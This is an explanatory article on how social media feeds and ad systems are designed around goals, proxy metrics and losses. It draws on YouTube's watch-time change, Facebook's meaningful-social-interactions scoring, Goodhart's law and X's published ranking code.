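# Building machine-learning systems from goals and metrics: how feeds and ad systems are designed, tested and judged

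## What it means to build a system from a goal

Developers write most software to a specification, an exact statement of what a program must output for each input. For social media feeds, online advertising systems and, increasingly, chatbots, they instead pick a goal, find a number that roughly tracks it, and let a computer adjust the program until the number improves. A feed is the list of posts, videos or articles that an app puts in order for one user, and in most large apps today nobody has written down what that order should be.

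Given a list of numbers, a sorting program must return the same numbers in an order where none is smaller than the one before it. This rule determines the correct output for every list. A tester who enters 7, 2, 5 and gets back 2, 7, 5 has found a bug, and doesn't need to know why anyone wanted the list sorted. By contrast, when someone opens a video app with a billion clips, no rule determines which clip should come first. Engineers can argue for one or another, and the viewer can say afterwards whether it was any good, but a tester has no specification for marking the choice right or wrong.

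Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook for software engineers, illustrates the same distinction with two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its description cites the part of the tax code that determines the result. The other transcribes speech, and its description gives the task but no test for when a transcript is good enough. Kästner argues that developers turn to machine learning "precisely because we do not know how to specify and implement specific ...", and so they ask whether the result works well enough on average. He adds that complete specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers routinely work from vague ones. The difference is therefore one of degree, and feeds are among the least completely specified systems.

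Even an exact specification can miss its goal. Kästner's example is a Lufthansa plane that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The designers rightly wanted to keep the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, from engaging in the air. Software cannot directly detect whether a plane is in the air, so they assumed that a plane is on the ground when each landing gear carries at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turn faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, and the program blocked the reversers exactly as specified. Anyone who reads that specification can identify the assumption that failed. A feed relies on similar assumptions, for instance that a person who watches a clip to the end valued it. But no specification says which clip the feed should show, so the feed can waste a person's evening without violating one.

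### Four layers

Suppose the video app plays short clips one after another and earns its money from advertisements. The app uses a model, a mathematical function whose numerical settings a training program has fitted to past examples. The model's inputs, called features, are properties of the case at hand, such as the length of a clip or the hour of the day. Its output is a prediction, such as a 70 per cent chance that this viewer will watch this clip to the end. The question of what the app "optimises" could have four different answers, all of them true in a way.

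| Layer | In the video app | When the company learns the value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People keep using the app for years because it is worth their time, and the company earns money from it | Never, for a single decision |
| North-star metric | The share of this month's users who are still active six months later | After six months |
| Proxy metric | Minutes watched per user per day | The next day |
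| Loss | The penalty for wrong predictions about who will finish which clip | As soon as the viewer finishes or swipes away |

The goal is the least clearly defined of the four. According to YouTube's *Recommendations* page, the core job is to help people find videos that they want to watch and that will give them value, but value cannot be measured directly. Different parties also want different things. Kästner describes a chatbot that lawyers license to attract clients. If it answers legal questions better, visitors are happier, but fewer of them need a lawyer. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich observes that colleagues often cannot agree on the true objective, and that often there isn't one. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy argue that because social media platforms sell attention, their feeds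 serve "advertisers first and users second".

A north-star metric is a number, but it still isn't the goal. Someone who opens the app every day after six months may love it or may just be unable to stop. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) points out that the metric can also move one way in the short run and another in the long run, because novelty wears off and users and systems both keep learning.

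A more practical problem with a north star metric such as retention is that it barely moves. Companies judge changes by A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to the current system or a changed one and compare the results. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a paper from Netflix, notes that the vast majority of product changes, including changes to recommendation algorithms, shift retention so slightly that only very large experiments can detect it. Companies therefore use proxy metrics, which respond sooner and more visibly. But they use several at once, and these can conflict. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes results that ShareChat, a large short-video platform, might see, such as fewer but longer sessions, or more views but fewer engagements. With no specification to settle which version is correct, ShareChat's staff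 have to work out which one better serves the north star.

The loss is the measure least connected to users' happiness, because it measures only how wrong the predictions are. A common loss, cross-entropy, sets the penalty at −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what then happened. If the model gave a 70 per cent chance that a viewer would finish a clip and the viewer finished it, the penalty is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If it had given 10 per cent, the penalty would be about 2.30. But if the model gives a dull clip a 10 per cent chance of being finished and the viewer swipes away, the penalty is only about 0.11, because the model gave that outcome a probability of 0.9. A model can therefore reach a low loss by correctly predicting that viewers will swipe away from dull clips. Watch time rises only when other code uses the predictions to rank better clips higher. Zinkevich therefore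 tells engineers to look for a different change if theirs improves the loss but worsens the product.

All four layers appear in a ranking system that Netflix tested in 2026. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve member satisfaction and retention. Because long-term metrics are noisy and slow, it uses proxies, which are estimates from historical data of which kinds of viewing tend to precede lasting use. The loss includes a cross-entropy over the catalogue that gives more weight to examples with a higher estimated value. The new system improved a ranking score on past data by about 1.6 per cent over the old one. In a four-week A/B test on roughly a tenth of Netflix's traffic, it improved the company's core online metric by 0.006 per cent. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but they illustrate how little a company's core metric can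 move when predictions improve.

A change can raise a metric for one part of a platform while lowering it for the whole. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that counts the value of what viewers go on to do elsewhere on the site when they ignore the suggestions beside a video. When the engineers set that value to zero in an experiment, the satisfaction measure credited to those suggestions rose by 0.2 per cent, but the same measure for the whole platform fell by 0.46 per cent.

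### In what sense there is no recipe

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Cristos Goodrow (2021), who had spent more than a decade building that system, wrote that it does not run off a "recipe book" and learns daily from over 80 billion signals, such as clicks, watch times and survey answers. The recipe-book claim is true of the outcomes but of little else, because the training procedure is exact, and so is the serving code, which runs when a viewer opens the app. Wu and colleagues publish their loss functions, the order in which training applies them, and the formula that turns the model's outputs into a ranking. With the same settings and inputs, the formula gives the same scores, although the system occasionally moves a random video to the top to gather fresh data.

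The model's settings, which come from the past few days of viewing, determine what each viewer sees, so the same code will produce a different feed next week. Nobody writes a line such as "show this viewer the tennis highlights". But Goodrow's post also lists many decisions that people did write down. For example, YouTube counts only videos that viewers rate at four or five stars towards what it calls valued watch time, and it moves videos down the list if a classifier marks them as borderline misinformation.

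Researchers disagree about how far the lack of a recipe excuses a company for what its system does. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy say that feed algorithms share a few basic parts and that their differences are easy to describe. They object when firms portray these algorithms as great beasts that they can steer but never tame, because the portrayal is inaccurate and lets firms take credit for good results while dodging blame for bad ones. Edelson (2025) argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that a feed's output depends heavily on its goals and on the design choices people make to reach them. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan (2023) agrees that the algorithms are simple to understand, but thinks engineers have very little control over their effects, which emerge as users, creators and software react to one another.

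These views can be reconciled. An engineer can know exactly how a system picks clips and still fail to foresee what creators will film once they learn what it picks. But the engineers chose the proxy, and that choice can lead to outcomes nobody specified.

### Why developers work this way

Engineers build systems from goals partly because of scale. YouTube sorts through billions of videos, and no staff could write instructions for each. Zinkevich advises starting with a simple hand-written rule, such as ranking apps by number of installs, and switching to machine learning once the rules become too complicated to maintain, because a learned model is easier to update.

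Goodrow recalls that early YouTube ranked videos by popularity, so a viewer who mostly watched cooking videos would find sport and music on the homepage. Personalising a feed requires a separate judgement for every pairing of person and item. Meta, for example, predicts how likely each user is to comment on each post, and combines that with other predictions into a score used to order the feed.

Narayanan argues that engagement stands in for higher goals because there is no good way to measure how one small decision about what to show a person affects those goals in the long run. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, perhaps even some civic good, but these goals don't help a program make that decision. He gives the example of a heavy TikTok user who spends an hour a day on 20-second videos and skips half of them. That user sees about 360 videos a day, and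 more than half a million over four years. In the video app, a similar viewer would see some 65,000 clips in six months before the north-star metric gave a single yes-or-no result, and that result would not show which clips contributed to it.

Engineers at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, expressed the same gap mathematically. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) first defines an ideal objective, the expected total of future returns to the site, with later returns given less weight. It then defines a proxy objective based on what users do with the items they later see, such as clicking, saving or downloading them.

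Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Such a score is useful because a response can be recorded for every item shown, such as whether the user tapped it or how long they stayed. Zinkevich recommends training the model on directly observed acts, such as whether a user clicked a link, and leaving questions like "did the user visit the next day?" to A/B tests. This approach assumes that engaged users tend to return and see more advertisements. Narayanan notes that developers know this is an assumption and weigh many other considerations alongside the engagement score. The forecasts are also poor for individual users, who engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok.

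Advertising works the same way. Each time an ad space opens, an auction picks the ad to show by comparing advertisers' bids, usually together with predictions of how the user will respond.

### From newest-first lists to learned ranking

Narayanan distinguishes feeds by how posts reach users. In a subscription feed, users see what the accounts they follow have posted. In a network feed, they also see what those accounts repost, so a post can spread from person to person. In an algorithmic feed, software shows each user the posts it predicts they will engage with, regardless of who posted them. Platforms mix these designs, but over two decades their emphasis has shifted from subscription to network to algorithm. Twitter ran an almost pure network feed until it introduced ranking in 2016, and TikTok's main page is the best-known algorithmic feed.

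A subscription feed in date order is a sorting program with a specification that a tester could check it against. This ordering worked less well as the volume of posts grew. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it began ranking, its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds. Facebook had turned to rules years earlier. Its 2010 EdgeRank formula scored each item by the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. Engineers set the numbers by hand, for instance scoring photos higher than text.

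Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank and has since been taking over the remaining hand-made parts. At YouTube, Wu and colleagues trained a model to replace a hand-designed function that combined the various predictions into one score. X published the code of its main feed on 20 January 2026. According to the accompanying documentation, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Netflix's existing ranker uses thousands of engineered features, but Li and colleagues tested one that instead uses a language model to read a member's viewing history as text. People still decide what counts as success. At Netflix, they set the thresholds above which a play counts as good and adjust the balance between films, games and live events.

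### The cycle of work

Without a specification, developers never reach a point where the program is correct, so they work in a cycle. They choose a metric to stand for the goal. They build models that predict user actions, and code that turns the predictions into a feed or an advertisement. They test each change on randomly chosen users and keep it if the metric rises and no other measure they track falls too far. Later they check whether the short-term result held up over months. When something unplanned appears, such as a large number of clips with misleading titles, they work out which part of the system or which user habit caused it. Someone inside or outside the company also audits the system, which means examining its behaviour or construction to answer a stated question. Then the cycle begins again, but unlike a sorting program, the system now affects its own input, because the next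 model learns from viewers' reactions to the feed that the last one arranged.

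## Choosing a metric to stand for the goal

The cycle begins with a proxy metric, and feed builders have five main kinds to choose from. They can count clicks, add up minutes watched, or track which users come back later. They can also ask users what they thought of an item, or award points for likes, comments and shares. Each kind falls short in some way of the ideal proxy, which would be available immediately, exist for every item, contain little noise, resist gaming by content creators, and stay close to the goal.

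| Candidate | Speed | Coverage | Noise | Ease of gaming | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Seconds | Every item shown | High: people click before they know what they will get | Very easy, with a misleading title or picture | Low |
| Watch time | Minutes | Every item shown, with zero for those ignored | Moderate: a long stay can mean interest or inertia | Harder, though creators can pad a video or delay the payoff | Middling |
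| Weighted interactions | Minutes to days | Few items per user | High: a comment can be praise or fury | Easy, by starting arguments | Depends on the weights |
| Survey answers | Seconds, when someone answers | Very few items, so a model guesses the rest | Moderate: mood, wording and who bothers to reply | Hard for creators | Fairly high for the user's goals |
| Return visits | A day to several months | Every user, but no single item | High: people come back for many reasons | Hard for creators, easier for the company, which can send notifications | High for the company's goals |

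Measures that are available quickly and cover everything tend to reflect the goal least well. Companies therefore combine different measures, or train a model to predict a sparse one, such as a survey answer, from plentiful ones, such as clicks. YouTube and Facebook have both changed their main metric, and people inside both companies have described what happened afterward.

### YouTube: from clicks to valued watch time

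Before 2012, YouTube picked search results and suggested videos to drive views, which rewarded whatever attracted clicks. YouTube admitted this to creators in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, which mentioned cleavage in thumbnails. In YouTube's later account, Goodrow describes a tennis fan in 2011 looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and keeps finding people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Suppose the fan abandons five such videos after ten seconds each and then watches 20 minutes of real footage. Measuring clicks would favor the bedroom videos by five to one, whereas measuring watch time would favor the real footage by 1,200 seconds to 50.

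YouTube switched from views to watch time for suggested videos in March 2012 and then for search, where it reported "less clicking, more watching". Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, while watch time rose. If views had still been the company's main metric, the change would have failed an A/B test.

YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. It also wanted more revenue for its partners, and it compared its 4 billion hours of viewing a month with the several hours a day that an average household watches television. So watch time suited both the viewers' goals and the company's, provided that longer viewing did mean happier viewers.

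Creators soon tried to game the new metric. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither trick would reliably work, because its system measured how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including what the viewer watched next. TikTok, by contrast, treats watching a clip to the end as a strong signal, Narayanan notes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He suggests that this might be why clips under 15 seconds still dominate there, although the app no longer limits length.

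Watch time also includes hours that people regret. Goodrow mentions staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore added the star ratings it uses to measure valued watch time, and it asks viewers to explain a very high or low rating. Because not everyone answers, it trains a model on the replies to predict what everyone else would have said. For most viewings, the "survey answer" in YouTube's system is therefore a prediction about a viewing that YouTube never asked about. YouTube keeps some replies out of the training so that it can check the predictions against them.

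Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight YouTube gives that guess. When Fortune (2019) reported on new metrics at YouTube, the company did not say whether it had abandoned watch time, and a spokeswoman said only that it used many metrics. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers. Goodrow's 2021 list of signals includes clicks and watch time as well as the surveys, so YouTube evidently added the new measure without dropping the old ones.

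### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports that by December the company had a plan to refocus its News Feed on a new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI). *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over public content, and posts that start conversations over posts that people only look at. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that the product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact (Fortune, 2018).

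Facebook's public reason for choosing the metric was well-being. Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing is worse for people than contact with others, and he expected time on the site to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a second reason in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents. Interactions had been falling, and Facebook chose the metric partly to reverse the decline because staff feared that users would eventually leave if it continued. One data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

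MSI was a points system that gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation, and 30 for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one BuzzFeed post, a list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the post earned 480,000 points for comments and 65,000 for shares, as much as a post with 545,000 likes. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race.

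The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen, as predicted, the drop in comments had slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. But when the company surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers it estimated that it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

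This evidence is suggestive but well short of an experiment. Publishers and parties were describing their own conduct and had an interest in blaming the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also report a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking and denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, but did not discuss MSI. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, acknowledged that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation.

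Facebook came to judge proposed fixes to MSI by their effect on MSI itself. Its data scientists identified a component called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo about the meeting, would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

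Facebook also changed the points it gave emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in a Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, that each of the newer reactions counted as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 Facebook cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. After the cut, people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before.

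Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the Post's headline for singling out anger when the fivefold weight applied to all the new emoji. The usage figures partly support this objection. In a typical week users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji and one per like, anger would supply about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Anger was a small part of the total, but it was disproportionately common on the worst posts and could still affect which of them rose. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments, such as a lone full stop, which had each been worth 15 likes.

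### Why behaviour can misreport preference

A company that measures clicks, minutes or comments is using what people do as evidence of what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can fail even at a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

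Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as the user's real ones. An average item is worth *v* to the reflective self, while the same moment spent elsewhere would be worth *W*. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the impulsive self takes the next item whether or not the reflective self wants it. The researchers call *p* the content's moreishness.

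A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the user is only there because the impulsive self keeps going, which lasts for *p*/(1 − *p*) items and costs *W* each time. So, on average:

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

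If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows this calculation for clips worth 1.5 each, when the time would be worth 1 elsewhere.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
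| Past the limit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Two versions of an app can both produce sessions of 14 items but leave the user with a net value of 7 in one and 1 in the other. A company that sees only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value. In practice, moreish clips may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and value rise together for a while before diverging.

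In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, which is also a reason to prefer return visits to minutes spent. But a user who gains 0.1 from each session returns just as one who gains 7 does, so return visits would show only that the app is better than nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out the way past use changes what a person wants next, which is one feature of addiction. Where that happens, even a return visit may be a misleading sign of what the user prefers.

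### Asking people instead

Designers can use surveys to get users' considered judgments. Meta (2026) describes how Facebook does this for Reels, its short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It converts the ratings to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. It then uses the resulting probability in the formula that orders the videos.

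When Meta's older rules for guessing interests from behaviour marked a video as a match, the user agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent, so more than a third of its supposed matches are still wrong. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

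Survey answers are extremely sparse (Meta collects thousands a day), and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. A company can correct only for differences that it records. The wording of the question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time, and another asked how likely the user was to return for more posts like it. The correlation between users' average answers to these two was 0.63, so either one accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the other.

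The question about returning predicted next-day visits better than the other questions or engagement did, which makes it attractive to a company that wants people to come back. But a guest who can't stop eating chips could honestly say they were "very likely" to return. Satisfied viewers can also be misinformed, and Goodrow says that YouTube doesn't want to recommend flat-earth videos, however highly their viewers rate them. And someone may ask for documentaries but enjoy comedy, and it isn't obvious that a metric should ignore that enjoyment.

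Engagement and stated preference sometimes conflict. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Goodrow reports no such pattern at YouTube, where watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months after the company demoted tabloid-style videos. Along with the Reels test and the removal of points for angry reactions, this suggests that a more satisfying feed need not lose users. But all three results come from the companies, which have little reason to publish evidence that a change pleased users but reduced traffic. Experiments that compare engagement with stated preference provide a more independent check.

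### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to track its goal less well once someone optimises it. It comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. Any imperfect measure contains some error, so picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range where anyone has checked how the measure relates to the goal. Twenty minutes of viewing may well be better than ten, but that doesn't show that seven hours are better than six.

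In the causal form, the people in charge change the measure without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises the grades. In August 2026 YouTube began counting a view from a video's first frame, and PPC Land observes that public totals went up although nobody was paying more attention. The adversarial form involves other people pursuing their own aims, such as the Polish party that turned negative or the users who typed full stops under posts.

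The regressional form is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose a clip's score in the video app is its true value plus bait, meaning anything that raises the score without making the clip more worth watching. Measure both relative to the average clip, so that each has mean 0, and let each have a variance of 1. Suppose also that they are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The best estimate of a clip's value is then its score multiplied by value's share of the total variance:

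Expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of bait)

A clip that scores 4 has an expected value of 4 × 1/2 = 2, so half of its score is expected to come from bait, even though nobody has tried to cheat. If creators learn what the app rewards and some take to bait far more than others, the variance of bait could rise to 4. A clip that scores 4 would then have an expected value of only 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

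High scores also become more common. At first, only about one clip in 430 scores 4 or more, and a clip that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. Once the creators have adapted, about one in 430 scores 6.3 or more, and a clip that scores 6.3 has an expected value of about 1.3. Anyone watching only the metric would therefore see a large improvement at the top of the feed, even though the clips there had become less valuable.

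*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since a developer who knows how noisy the score is can discount it. But when a feed uses a single score, multiplying it by 1/5 for every clip corrects the estimates of value and leaves the clips in the same order. To change the order, the developer needs other evidence, such as survey answers, of which clips contain more bait.

The example is simplified. Creators who spend their effort on bait may have less left for substance, so bait and value may not be independent. If every creator added the same amount of bait, all scores would rise and the ranking would stay the same. The most important assumption is that bait follows a bell curve. Suppose instead that 99 clips in 100 have no bait and the rest have either +10 or −10, in equal numbers. The variance of bait is still 1. But a clip that scores 4 now almost certainly has a value of 4,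 while one that scores 10 has an expected value of about 0, because its score is far more likely to come from bait than from value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution, the rare and extreme gaps between measure and goal. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

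### What to optimise instead

Many proposed laws would restrict personalised ranking or push platforms back to date order. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, think this misses better options, and point out that date order rewards accounts that post constantly. They want platforms to optimise for long-term value to users, with each platform choosing its own method. Platforms would have to publish the weights in their formulas and the metrics they use to measure long-term value and to judge their product teams. Users could choose between different feeds. Minors would by default get a feed built for long-term value, or one without personalisation if the platform doesn't know enough to build it. Platforms would also continuously withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the results and let an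 independent auditor check them.

Moehring and colleagues also advise designers to rely on stronger signals of what a user wants, such as a long comment rather than a click or a like. Facebook's experience with MSI is a reason for caution, because the metric gave significant comments 30 times the weight of a like and people learned to start arguments. A signal may stay strong only while nobody gains from producing it. The long experiments seem sounder because they could expose any failing proxy, although that still requires statistical checks on how well a proxy predicts long-run results.

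Platforms now say they pursue something similar. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, told creators in a September 2026 interview that the objective is long-term user value, and that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He said the weights vary with the person and the device, so time spent may matter more on a television and likes more on a phone. Search Engine Journal also quotes him on satisfaction surveys, which are meant to capture how viewers feel as well as what they do. PPC Land notes that the interview included no supporting data or published methodology. Meta reports that the Reels survey model improved its top-level measure of user retention.

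Court cases have produced some evidence of what the companies track internally. In a deposition for a New Mexico trial, Zuckerberg said that time spent had been a major goal until some point in 2017 and that the company had since focused on other metrics (Fortune, 2026). In another trial, according to the Daily Journal, a lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these reflected an effort to maximise scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. A milestone could be a forecast or a target, and the difference matters a great deal to the team responsible for it. If platforms had to publish the metrics they use to judge their teams, outsiders could check which it was without waiting for a trial.

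## Turning the metric into a ranked feed

A metric such as comments or minutes watched measures what users have already done, but a feed has to rank posts before the user sees them. Feed software therefore predicts what the user would do with each post and combines the predictions into a ranking score, which it uses to sort the posts. The social network X has published an unusually detailed account of how it does this.

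X released code for its main feed, For You, in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Larger updates followed in May and August. The August update added the weights used in X's scoring formula, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by an unnamed author who went through the August code with an AI's help, traces a single request from start to finish. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35.

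### Finding candidates

A large model would take too long to score every post on X for every user, so faster programs pick out candidates first. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the notes to its May release. One, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix retrieval, searches the rest of the network for posts the user might like. Facebook's feed has a similar mixture, which Meta describes as posts from people the user is already connected to and people they may not yet know.

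Phoenix retrieval represents each user and each post as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. One part of the model computes the user's embedding from their details and past actions, and another part computes an embedding for each post. The software then scores a post by multiplying the numbers in matching positions in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the user's were 0.9 and 0.2. A tennis clip with 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a recipe with 0.1 and 0.9 would score 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the tennis clip would be the better match. Real embeddings are much longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X released in May), and training sets the numbers without anyone assigning them meanings. Because a post's embedding doesn't depend on who is looking, X can compute it once and use it for everybody.

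Antipov names another program, SimClusters, that looks for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. If none of the sources retrieves a post, it cannot appear in the feed, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly.

The software next removes duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts behind a paywall, and any post from a blocked account or containing a muted word. It also removes old posts. Antipov gives a limit of 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found different limits for different sources. These filters are among the few parts of a feed that have a specification. If a post from a blocked account gets through, a tester can call it a bug without knowing the feed's goal.

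Filters for spam, violence and other unwanted material are less clear-cut because many depend on a classifier's prediction. X applies these after ranking, which is why it selects 50 posts to fill 35 places. It also applies 26 fewer checks to posts from accounts the user follows. A classifier tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and hiding one of those does more harm if the user follows its author. An account's followers may therefore still see a post that X has removed from everyone else's recommendations.

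### Predicting what the user will do

Phoenix also contains the ranking model, which estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, which processes a sequence of items and calculates how much information to draw from the others for each one. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had made public and that gives a probability for each possible next word in a text. The adapted model takes the series of posts that a user has liked, replied to or shared, together with a new post, and gives a probability for each possible action on the new post.

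In May, X listed 15 such actions. Eleven were signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, pausing on a post or following its author. The other four were marking a post as "not interesting", reporting it, muting its author and blocking its author. By August the model made about 60 predictions, including some of quantities, such as how many seconds the user would spend looking at a post.

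X trained the model to predict actions such as likes and blocks separately, rather than a single measure of relevance, because it has a record of every like and block and nobody can observe relevance. Separate predictions also let X change how much a reply counts without retraining the model.

The model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so X can store the scores and reuse them. It keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and someone who refreshes the feed within that time may see much the same posts as before.

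### Adding up the predictions

To get from some 60 predictions to one number, the software multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

Ranking score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.004 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 0.04 and 0.010. These probabilities are invented, but the company has published the two larger reply weights below.

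| Value of a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 like | 0.10 + 0.004 = 0.104 | 0.04 + 0.010 = 0.050 | A |
| 10 likes (X, August 2026) | 0.10 + 0.040 = 0.140 | 0.04 + 0.100 = 0.140 | Tie |
| 27 likes (Twitter, 2023) | 0.10 + 0.108 = 0.208 | 0.04 + 0.270 = 0.310 | B |

The ratio of 27 comes from weights that the company published separately from its code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. In August 2026 a like still had a weight of 0.5, but a reply had only 5. The user and the posts are the same in every row of the table. Post A leads by 0.06 on likes and post B by 0.006 on replies, so B comes first whenever a reply has more than ten times the weight of a like.

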